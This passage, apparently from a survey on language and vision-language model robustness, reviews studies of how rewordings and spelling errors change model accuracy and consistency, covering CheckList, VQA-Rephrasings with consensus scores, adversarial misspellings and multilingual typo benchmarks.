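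Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, later showed how such a repair can go wrong. A sentiment model was oversensitive, labelling neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. After they fine-tuned it on corrected examples, it became overstable and often predicted "neutral" for any statement about immigration, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". After every repair, Ribeiro and Lundberg therefore search for new failures and retrain. They also note that a test is no longer valid once its items are in the training data.

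### From rules to checklists

SEARs detect only oversensitivity, because every rule is supposed to leave the answer unchanged. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made such rules one part of a broader method called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

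- A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences with known answers. A template such as "I {didn't, can't say I} {love, like} the {food, flight}" produces all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.
- An invariance test makes a label-preserving change, as a SEAR does. Replacing one city with another shouldn't alter the sentiment of a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive.

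The last two types work on unlabelled text because they are based on metamorphic testing, which Cho and colleagues later applied to large language models. Directional tests can also expose overstability, for example if a model still labels two questions as duplicates after the tester replaces "England" with "Turkey" in only one of them.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and on fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives some of the failure rates in percent. A model fails an invariance test if its answer changes and the answer's probability moves by more than 0.1.

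| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word replaced (invariance) | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Place name replaced (invariance) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negative phrase added (directional) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor" (functionality) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (functionality) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

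BERT was right on 91.5% of the ordinary test sentences containing a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of the sentences in the last row. A model can fail nearly 100% of a test without lacking the whole ability, because all the sentences in a test share one pattern. RoBERTa's results on a different task, recognizing duplicate questions, show why it helps to read tests in pairs. It always distinguished "a biased person" from "a person who is not biased", but 88.6% of the time it failed to match "a positive person" with "a person who is not negative". It seems to have treated any negation as a difference, which gives the right answer only in the first test.

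The method helped the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service find many unknown bugs in about five hours, although they had already tested the service extensively. In a controlled study, 18 people spent two hours each testing BERT on duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those with the list of abilities 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates 6.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the short list of abilities. Each group had only six people, and the participants rated the severity of their own bugs, although an outside rater gave nearly identical totals.

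*Beyond Accuracy* won the Best Overall Paper award at ACL 2020, a leading conference on language processing, and others widely adapted its approach. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists versions for machine translation, hate speech detection, clinical text and 12 languages of different types, but criticizes how hard the templates are to design. Ribeiro and Lundberg had GPT-3 suggest the tests instead, with a person accepting or rejecting each suggestion. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute this way as with CheckList, including some in areas where the earlier tests had found almost none. For example, Microsoft's service labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral. A model can therefore have a low failure rate on a template and still make errors on sentences that differ by a single letter.

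### Searching for rewordings with language models

Researchers have continued to search for semantically equivalent adversaries with large language models, mostly without rewriting rules. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The language model GPT-4.1-Nano generates rewordings. The program keeps those that make the target model more likely to choose a particular wrong option, and a stronger model, GPT-4.1-Mini, checks that each means the same as the original. The best rewordings that pass both tests become the starting point for the next round.

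Liang and colleagues used 347 questions for which all their target models assigned the highest probability to the correct option. They counted the attack as successful on a question if at least one of 30 answers contained both a wrong option and a false or unfaithful explanation. They also asked each original question 30 times, providing a baseline that several earlier studies lacked.

| Model | Original question (%) | Reworded question (%) |
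|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 36.9 |

Llama-3-8B answered most of the original questions wrong at least once, so rewording accounts for less than a quarter of its 81.2%. GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano did so on fewer than 10% of the original questions in most subjects, and rewording raised that rate by at least 20 percentage points in most of them.

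The rewordings are less certain to be equivalent than the paper suggests. Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero, but they measured it with the same model that had filtered the rewordings. Two people checked a sample of that model's judgements, and one agreed with only 77% of the pairs it had accepted, the other with only 68%. If 32% of the successful attacks were invalid, Qwen's rate would still be about 25%, well above its baseline, but Llama-3-8B's would drop to about 55%, below its baseline. The search may also favor invalid rewordings, because a question whose meaning has changed is more likely to get a different answer.

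Liang and colleagues also found that the successful rewordings were longer and more varied in vocabulary than the original questions, and they suggest that this obscures the point of the question. But they didn't compare successful rewordings with failed ones, so the difference may only reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano rewords questions. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends the method to questions without answer options by selecting the rewording whose answer gets the worst score on a scale of factual errors.

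No published study appears to have applied the 2018 procedure or the original CheckList tests to the leading models of 2026. The CheckList tests are public and need only a model's predictions, but the 2018 procedure would have to find new rules for each model because it selects them to target that model's weaknesses.

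## Human rephrasings of questions about images

Ribeiro and colleagues selected rules such as "color" → "colour" and "What" → "Which" because they made a model fail. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead measured how visual question answering (VQA) models handle ordinary variation in wording. People reworded the questions for their test set, VQA-Rephrasings, and nobody searched for wordings that cause errors. A drop in accuracy on this set is therefore closer to what a user would notice than the flip rate of a rule selected because it causes errors.

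### Collecting the rewordings

Shah and colleagues randomly picked one question for each of the 40,504 validation images in VQA v2.0, Goyal and colleagues' balanced dataset. Workers saw each question with its correct answer and wrote three rewordings that should have the same answer. In a second round, people compared each rewording with the original and rejected it if it was ungrammatical or if the two questions could plausibly have different answers. They rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, or about 1.1%, and workers wrote replacements. By comparison, crowdworkers had judged 18% of SCPN's template-based rewordings not to be paraphrases.

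The instructions may have helped. Shah and colleagues tried four versions on 50 questions and got the best rewordings when they showed workers only bad examples and explained what was wrong with them.

Two features of the set could still make models look worse than they are. First, people rewording a question must avoid the wording that came naturally to the first person, so the rewordings are probably a little less typical than unprompted questions. They are also longer, averaging 7.15 words, against 6.32 in VQA v2.0. Second, the answer key comes from ten people who answered the original wording, so a model may give an answer that suits the new wording but that none of the ten gave. Shah and colleagues don't report how people score on the rewordings, so it is unclear how much this matters.

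### The consensus score

Each original question and its three rewordings form a group of n = 4. Shah and colleagues define the consensus score CS(k) of a group as the share of its subsets of k questions in which the model gets every question right. If the model answers m of the n questions correctly, this is

CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n, and C(m, k) is 0 if k is larger than m. The score for a model is the average over all groups. An answer counts as fully right if at least one of the ten people gave it, which is more lenient than ordinary VQA accuracy.

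Suppose a model gets three of the four questions right:

| k | Subsets of that size | Subsets with every answer right | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One wrong answer lowers a group's CS(1) by a quarter but reduces its CS(4) to zero, so CS(4) can fall much faster than accuracy, depending on how the errors are spread across groups. If a model gets 60% of all questions right and its errors always affect whole groups, CS(4) is also 60%. If the errors occur independently, CS(4) is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

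The scores of MUTAN, the weakest of the four models that Shah and colleagues tested, lie between these extremes. Its CS(1) is 56.68% and its CS(4) is 32.76%, but CS(4) would be about 10% if its errors were independent. Many questions are therefore easy or hard for MUTAN in any wording, but for a large share of the rest, the wording determines whether it answers correctly. Its CS(2) of 43.63% and CS(3) of 38.94% can't both be exact, because in groups of four the drop from one k to the next can't grow, and MUTAN's grows from 4.7 to 6.2 points at the last step.

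### Four models of 2017 and 2018

MUTAN's ordinary accuracy was 59.08% on the original questions and 46.87% on the rewordings. The table gives percentages for all four models. The validation column covers the whole validation set rather than the sampled questions, on which MUTAN scored about two points lower. The last two columns are for copies of the models that Shah and colleagues trained with their own method.

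| Model | Validation set | Rewordings | CS(4) | Rewordings, new training | CS(4), new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 61.04 | 46.87 | 32.76 | not given | not given |
| BUTD | 65.05 | 51.22 | 34.47 | 52.58 | 42.55 |
| Pythia | 65.78 | 54.20 | 39.49 | 55.65 | 44.30 |
| BAN | 66.04 | 55.87 | 39.87 | 56.59 | 48.18 |

BUTD won the yearly VQA competition in 2017, and an ensemble of Pythia models won it in 2018. Yet Pythia got at least one of the four wordings wrong in about 60% of the groups. MUTAN uses a pretrained sentence encoder for the question, while the other three models build it up from separate words. MUTAN still lost at least as much accuracy as the others.

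The losses are larger than those for entailment, where Verma and colleagues found that rewording one or both sentences barely changed the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa. Pretraining on large amounts of text may partly explain the difference, since none of the VQA models used a network like BERT.

### Training in a cycle

Collecting human rewordings for a whole training set is expensive, so Shah and colleagues had a second network write them during training. They call the method cycle-consistent training because it goes from a question to an answer, back to a question, and on to another answer:

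1. The VQA model receives an image and a question Q and predicts an answer A′.
2. A question generator receives A′ and the parts of the image that the VQA model attended to, and writes a new question Q′. It needs the attended parts because an answer like "yes" fits countless questions about the same picture.
3. The VQA model answers Q′. Its second answer, A″, should match A, the correct answer to the original question.

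Training minimizes the sum of three errors:

L = L_F(A, A′) + λ_G × L_G(Q, Q′) + λ_C × L_cycle(A, A″)

The first term penalizes wrong answers to the original question, as in ordinary training. The second penalizes a generated question that differs from the original, and the third penalizes wrong answers to the generated question. Shah and colleagues set the weights λ_G and λ_C to 1 and 0.5.

The generator often writes questions that make no sense or ask about something else, and training the model to give the old answer to a different question makes it less accurate. A gate therefore passes a generated question to the third step only if the VQA model already answers it correctly or if its encoding is very similar to the original's (a cosine similarity above 0.9). BUTD's accuracy on the validation set was 65.53% with the gate, slightly above the ordinary model's, and 60.84% without it, more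 than four points below the ordinary model's.

The other safeguard, late activation, switches on the cycle only after 5,500 training steps. If both networks started the cycle untrained, they could lower the errors by producing useless outputs that happen to be consistent with each other.

The new training raised CS(4) by 4.8 to 8.3 points, although the models never trained on VQA-Rephrasings. Accuracy on the rewordings rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, so most of the improvement in CS(4) came from right answers falling more often in the same groups rather than from additional right answers. BAN, the best model, still failed on at least one wording in more than half of the groups, and its accuracy on rewordings stayed about ten points below its ordinary accuracy.

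The design probably limits what the models can learn about unfamiliar wordings. The generator is trained to reproduce the original question, so its questions probably resemble those already in the dataset, and the gate removes many that don't. Retraining a model on human rewordings would have shown how much of the remaining gap more varied questions could close, but Shah and colleagues did not do this.

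### Separating rewording from chance

Researchers now ask such questions of vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images. Many of these models generate their words partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same question. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024), in *MM-R3*, measured this variation separately from the effect of rewording. They asked each question four times in the same words, and then asked three rewordings written by GPT-3.5. They defined consistency as the percentage of answer pairs that a text-similarity program scores above 0.7, whether or not the answers are right.

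| Model | Accuracy, repeated | Accuracy, reworded | Consistency, repeated | Consistency, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.06 | 46.99 | 85.42 | 60.87 |
| GPT-4V | 53.26 | 50.22 | 76.09 | 55.26 |
| Gemini | 47.50 | 39.35 | 86.75 | 58.26 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.05 | 36.31 | 93.25 | 55.34 |
| BLIP-2 | 30.29 | 25.13 | 100.00 | 48.15 |

Rewording questions lowers GPT-4o's consistency by 24.6 points beyond its random variation. Faulty rewordings could explain some of this drop, since people who checked a sample of 300 found 93% equivalent to the original. If the faults are independent, about 13.5% of pairs of rewordings contain at least one faulty question (1 − 0.93²), so these could account for at most a little over half of the drop. In one published example, the original question asks how many organizations don't plan to use social media when screening employees, while a reworded version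 also includes those that don't currently use it.

In another example, several models named the material of some vessels in a picture when asked directly, but answered "yes" to "Can you identify the material from which the vessels in the picture were made?" The prompt had demanded a very short answer, and "yes" is literally correct. Most people would still name the material, so this is a weakness, but more in interpreting polite requests than in understanding the picture.

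*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested eight ways of asking for the color of an object. Three smaller models gave the same answer to all eight wordings 81.7% of the time on average. InternVL-26B was right only 55 to 57% of the time when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe", compared with more than 76% for the other wordings. A test that includes these openings will therefore show a larger effect of rewording than one that only swaps words.

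Attempts to repair the inconsistency have had much the same result as cycle-consistent training, raising consistency more than accuracy. Chou and colleagues added a small trainable network to LLaVA 1.5M, which raised its consistency by about 10 points and its accuracy by 1.8 points. In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted a model separately for each test question. In one to four training steps, they pushed its answers to the rewordings toward one another and toward the most common answer, without using the correct answer. The consistency of Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 65.78% to 93.6% but its accuracy only from 66.72% to 72.14%, so some of the agreement is presumably on wrong answers.

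### Steady accuracy, unsteady answers

In several tests from 2025 and 2026, rewording hardly affects average accuracy. *OpenView* (2025) uses a language model to reword every question in a multiple-choice test about what lies outside the picture, and GPT-5's accuracy falls from 63.98% to 62.94%. These results don't yet show that newer models have closed the 12-point gap of 2019. A language model wrote these rewordings, and they may vary less than human ones, as automatic rewordings did for entailment. The multiple-choice format also keeps models from losing points for answering in an unexpected form.

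Average accuracy can also hide changes in both directions, as it did for entailment. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that read images of tissue samples showed no measurable loss of accuracy, but between 8 and 23% of their answers changed. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an InternVL model changed 37.6% of its answers about breast density after a rewording, while its accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Most of those changes were from one wrong answer to another. A model that is mostly guessing has no firm answer to keep, so these medical results may reflect weak knowledge of the subject more than sensitivity to wording.

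Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) provide evidence in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* that a model is more likely to be right when its answer stays the same across rewordings. They had a language model write ten rewordings of each question in NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 items about everyday photographs, and removed all randomness from the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B said "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" It gave the same answer to every wording for 67% of the items and was right on 85% of those. Its overall accuracy of 78.7% implies that it was right on only about 66% of the others.

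Users can therefore check an answer by asking again in different words and distrusting it if it changes. But this check misses many errors, because 15% of the stable answers were wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also fail under harmless rewordings, although their published tables for these two models cover only changes to the image.

### Size, training and looking at the picture

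It is hard to tell whether larger models are more robust to rewording, partly because each study measures something different. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a standard way to measure this robustness. There don't seem to be consensus scores for the leading models of 2026.

Larger models show no clear advantage in the existing comparisons. In the color test, Qwen2-VL-72B's answers to the reworded questions matched its answer to the first wording 93% of the time, about the same as the much smaller models, while InternVL-26B's matched only 80% of the time. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models in *PARC* and found that those from the same family tended to be sensitive to the same changes. The InternVL2 family was the most reliable, which they suspect is due to its training data. InternVL models did poorly in the color and mammography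 tests, which suggests that this advantage doesn't extend to every version or subject.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests how models judge from images how well a robot followed an instruction. When the instructions were reworded, the judgments of two small models trained for this task changed less than those of larger general models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

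The largest recent test, *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it classified as having the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. Between 3 and 37% of answers flipped, depending on the model and the source of the images. On the 500 questions that had caused the most flips across models, GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%, so their usual rates are probably lower.

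Swapping in a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", flipped 6 to 8% of answers. Rewordings such as "Is there any sign of X?" for "Is there X?" flipped 25 to 35%. A radiologist might well answer the two questions differently when the evidence is faint, so the higher figure probably includes some reasonable changes of answer. The exact rates are also uncertain. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of MedGemma-4B, reports that 0.16% of question pairs in PSF-Med flipped, whereas Sadanandan and Behzadan report between 6.7 and 13.1% for that model.

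Sadanandan and Behzadan's comparison of two sizes of MedGemma shows why a low flip rate can mislead. On questions about whether a finding is present, the 27-billion-parameter version flipped 9.4% of the time and the 4-billion version 18.2%, though the larger one flipped more often on the full set of questions about the same images. When the researchers replaced each X-ray with a plain gray image, the larger model still gave the same answer to 85.0% of the questions, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency therefore seems to come from relying little on the image. The 2019 consensus score is less prone to this problem because it gives no credit for repeating a wrong answer.

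## Spelling errors

A typo tends to produce a string of letters that is rare in or absent from a model's training data, whereas a rewording usually uses familiar words. The harm depends partly on how the model splits text into units, because each unit needs its own embedding.

### How a model reads a misspelled word

As in Naik and colleagues' spelling test, a model with embeddings only for whole words has none for a misspelling, so it uses the same placeholder for every unknown word. A character network builds embeddings from letters, so it can still use most of the letters in a misspelled word. BERT and most large language models use a subword tokenizer, which keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces from a fixed list.

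The table shows how leaving out the "p" in "development" changes its subword pieces. The pieces come from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how large language models process split words.

| Units | "development" | "develoment" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | its own embedding | the placeholder for unknown words |
| Characters | 11 letters | 10 of those letters, in the same order |
| Subwords | development | de, vel, oment |

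When a typo drops a letter, a subword model still receives the remaining letters, but it has had little training on the pieces they are split into. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) explains that a standard tokenizer always splits a word the same way, so even a common string of letters appears mostly inside longer pieces and seldom on its own. Varying the splits at random during training made models more robust to misspellings. A piece can also be misleading because it has an unrelated meaning. BERT's tokenizer splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", and *Noisy Text Data* (2020) points out that "nat" is a word for a supporter of national independence. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that changing one character disturbs the sequence of pieces far more than deleting the whole word.

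### Translating misspelled text

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems that translate French, German and Czech into English. They generated synthetic errors with simple programs and took natural errors from Wikipedia corrections and the writing of language learners. The table gives the German results in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a human translation.

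| Errors in the German text | Words built from characters | Characters only | Subwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 9.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| One letter replaced by a neighboring key | 6.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| All letters scrambled | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Natural errors | 14.0 | 12.7 | 10.7 |

Access to individual letters helped the character networks surprisingly little. These networks detect short runs of letters, and swapping two adjacent letters breaks most of the runs in a short word. For example, "noise" contains the pairs "no", "oi", "is" and "se", but only "no" remains in "nosie".

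The test was also severe. The synthetic errors affected every word, or every word of at least four letters for swaps, and few people make that many errors. When Naik and colleagues misspelled a single word, their character-aware encoder lost only about five points. Belinkov and Bisk could insert natural errors only where their lists contained a misspelling of the word, which was about 40% of the words in German, so the higher scores on natural errors don't show that these are easier.

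Natural spelling errors lowered Google Translate's score for German from 38.7 to 18.6. Accepting the first suggestion of Google's own spelling checker for each error raised it only to 25.0. For Czech, the checker made the translation slightly worse.

Belinkov and Bisk then retrained the system that builds words from characters on misspelled text. These are its BLEU scores for German:

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
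|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three mixed | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of error almost eliminated the loss in performance on that kind but did practically nothing for the others. In a sample of about 40 natural German errors, a third were phonetic spellings ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and another third omitted letters. The synthetic errors included neither type, which helps explain why training on them did not prepare models for real mistakes.

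The score of 34.6 on natural errors may overstate the system's robustness. Belinkov and Bisk used the same list of misspellings for training and testing, with an average of 2.5 for each of 1,344 German words, so the system could learn many of them as if they were extra vocabulary. They also replaced every occurrence of each listed word, so the system had little chance to learn the correct spellings, which probably explains its low score on clean text.

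A later experiment on the same translation benchmark conflicts with the earlier finding about synthetic errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a newer type of network, trained only on synthetic errors, became significantly better at translating text with many natural errors.

### The most harmful typo in a sentence

Belinkov and Bisk inserted errors without considering how they would affect the system. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) instead searched for the typo that would make a classifier fail. The classifiers labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

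The search could swap two adjacent letters, drop a letter, insert one, or replace one with a letter from a neighboring key. It did not change the first or last letter of a word, and it skipped short words and function words, so that people could still read the sentence. To find one harmful typo, it tried each permitted edit until the classifier's answer changed. To find two, it kept the edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most and tried every permitted edit to the remaining words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

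| Classifier | No typo | One chosen typo | Two chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Recurrent network, characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| BERT, retrained on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| BERT with a spelling checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| BERT with a word recognizer | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The edits rarely changed the meaning. When people checked 50 edited reviews that had fooled a classifier, they judged that 48 still expressed the same opinion.

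BERT and the character-level network lost more accuracy than the word-level network, although they can use the remaining letters of a misspelled word. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs the search can create. A word-level model replaces nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" with the same placeholder, so the search has few distinct inputs to try. A model that reads characters or subwords gets a different input for each misspelling. Inserting a single letter inside "beautiful" already gives about 200 variants (26 letters in eight positions), and the attack succeeds if any one of them causes an error.

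The word recognizer is a separate recurrent network that corrects the sentence before BERT reads it. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, and it predicts the intended word using the rest of the sentence. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this input, so swaps didn't lower BERT's accuracy once the recognizer was in place. If the recognizer can't identify a word, the version in the table replaces it with "a", which expresses no opinion.

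The recognizer that corrected the most words did not give the best protection. A version that consulted a second network, trained on more reviews, got 6.9% of words wrong instead of 10.6%, but BERT scored slightly lower with it (73.0% and 67.5%). Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, the number of different outputs the recognizer produces for a set of typos, divided by the number of typos. If ten misspellings of a word lead to two different outputs, the sensitivity is 0.2. Replacing every unidentified word with "a" keeps sensitivity low and leaves the search fewer options, but it also deletes information. In a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, it lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recognizer altered correctly spelled names.

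Pruthi and colleagues trained the recognizer on the same four kinds of edit that the search used. Given Belinkov and Bisk's results, it may do worse on misspellings based on how a word sounds.

### Random typos and chosen typos

BERT's 45.8% is a worst-case score, like an AddSent score, because a sentence counts as correct only if the classifier is right after every permitted edit. It doesn't mean that an ordinary typo changes half of BERT's answers. If a sentence allows 300 edits, each with an independent 1% chance of changing the answer, a random typo lowers accuracy by one point on average, but a search through all the edits finds one that changes the answer in 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of sentences. So if one model is tested on chosen typos and another on random ones, the gap between their scores doesn't show which is more robust. The worst case matters for a spam filter, since spammers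 choose their misspellings, but the average matters more when typos are accidental.

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) compares random and targeted typos on the same model and data. With one typo in each film review sentence, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.1% when the misspelled word was picked at random, and to 69.0% when it was the word with the greatest influence on the model's error. A typo in the least influential word lowered accuracy by about one point. The random figure probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary typos, because the published procedure tries several misspellings of a word and stops when the answer changes. With up to ten typos in random words, accuracy was 39.3%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

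The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. *KOMBO* (2026) tested Korean models with random typos and found that those with small units, such as characters, were much more robust than those with subwords. This is consistent with the results of Pruthi and colleagues, because a model that reads every letter can use the letters left intact by a random typo, but an adversarial search also has more ways to mislead it.

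### Keyboard typos in twelve languages

For large language models, the broadest test is *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025). They wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates how people mistype on the keyboard of each language:

- It picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one.
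- It never changes the first letter and prefers positions near the end of the word.
- It replaces a letter with the key to its left or right, inserts such a key, deletes a letter or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands.
- It leaves numbers alone, whether written as digits or as words, because changing them could change the correct answer.

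The program MulTypo adds typos to text based on the keyboard layout. At a typo rate of 10%, it adds five typos to a 50-word text. English readers judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about five out of 15 when the typos were not based on the keyboard layout. There was no significant difference for Arabic.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and found that the accuracy lost to typos depended heavily on the task. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models scored almost the same as before on natural language inference, but fell from over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. As the rate rose, accuracy fell most on mathematics, where Qwen went from about 40% without typos to 27% at a typo rate of 70%. Part of this difference comes from the format, because random guessing gets a third of the inference labels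 right but almost no mathematics answers.

The next table shows each language's loss at a 10% rate, as a percentage of the clean score. A negative number means the score rose.

| Models | English | German | French | Greek | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
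| OLMo | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 15.8 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 5.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and other languages with Latin script. Gemma's results fit this well, but Qwen lost more performance in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic. The tasks also differ between languages. Greek, for example, had no mathematics problems, which may be why models look so robust in it.

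Larger models generally lost less. The loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found clear drops even for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 when typos affected individual letters within Korean syllables.

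Solved examples in the prompt didn't narrow the gap either. Gemma and Qwen scored higher with up to three examples, but they improved about equally on clean and misspelled questions. The examples had typos at the same rate as the questions and included correct answers, so they showed how to handle such input. Zhao and colleagues did not test why the gap remained. The most likely explanation is that examples mostly clarify what kind of answer the task requires, which helps with any question, but don't help the model work out which word a new string of unfamiliar pieces stands for. A comparison with correctly spelled examples would have shown whether the typos in the examples reduced their benefit.

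### Typos and reasoning models

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that putting a typo in 10% of the words lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't. This happened even though writing out its reasoning gives a model more opportunity to work out what a misspelled word means. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four tests with 100 questions each.

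| GPT-5.4 | Clean | Neighboring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| With reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the damage, but the evidence is thin. With keyboard typos, the model lost 23 points with reasoning and 6 without it on a test of choosing how a passage continues. On questions about everyday physical tasks, it lost 8 points with reasoning and 16 without it. Each test had only 100 questions, so much of this variation could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that reasoning didn't protect the model. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) similarly found little relation between reasoning ability and robustness in models that use tools, although it covers many kinds of disturbance besides typos.

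The mathematics scores have a more basic problem, because Zhu and colleagues allowed typos in numbers. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem and its answer, but the answer key stays the same. When swaps affected a number, 77% of the open models' previously correct answers were marked wrong, compared with 33% when they didn't. Some of the 77% were presumably right answers to the altered problem, so the 33% is better evidence of a real weakness.

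Zhu and colleagues trace that weakness to the tokenizer. Swapping letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%, while adding fillers such as "um", which lengthens a prompt without splitting any words, lowered it only to 84.0%. But the number of split words can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B scored 91% with errors typical of scanned text and 79% with swaps, even though the scanning errors split more words. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors split words into more familiar pieces. Swapped digits might also account for some of the difference.

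Not all small models show this effect. *LANTERN* (2026) found only slight changes from character errors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a few models improved.

Correcting the text before the model answered questions about it was unreliable. For Llama-3.1-8B, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the loss from keyboard typos in reading comprehension but made the results worse when letters were swapped, because it often chose the wrong dictionary word. When the model was asked to correct the passage itself, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote facts that the questions depended on. Neither method can repair a mistyped number, because "84" looks as correct as "48".

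## Reworded and misspelled benchmark questions for large language models

Most studies test either typos or paraphrases, and each study uses its own questions and models, so comparing their results doesn't show which does more harm. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied both to the same multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos lowered every model's score by at least four points, while paraphrases written by a language model lowered most models' scores by about one point or less. Other researchers have measured larger losses from paraphrases, and the difference seems to depend mainly on who wrote the paraphrases and who checked them.

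### Fifteen ways to alter a question

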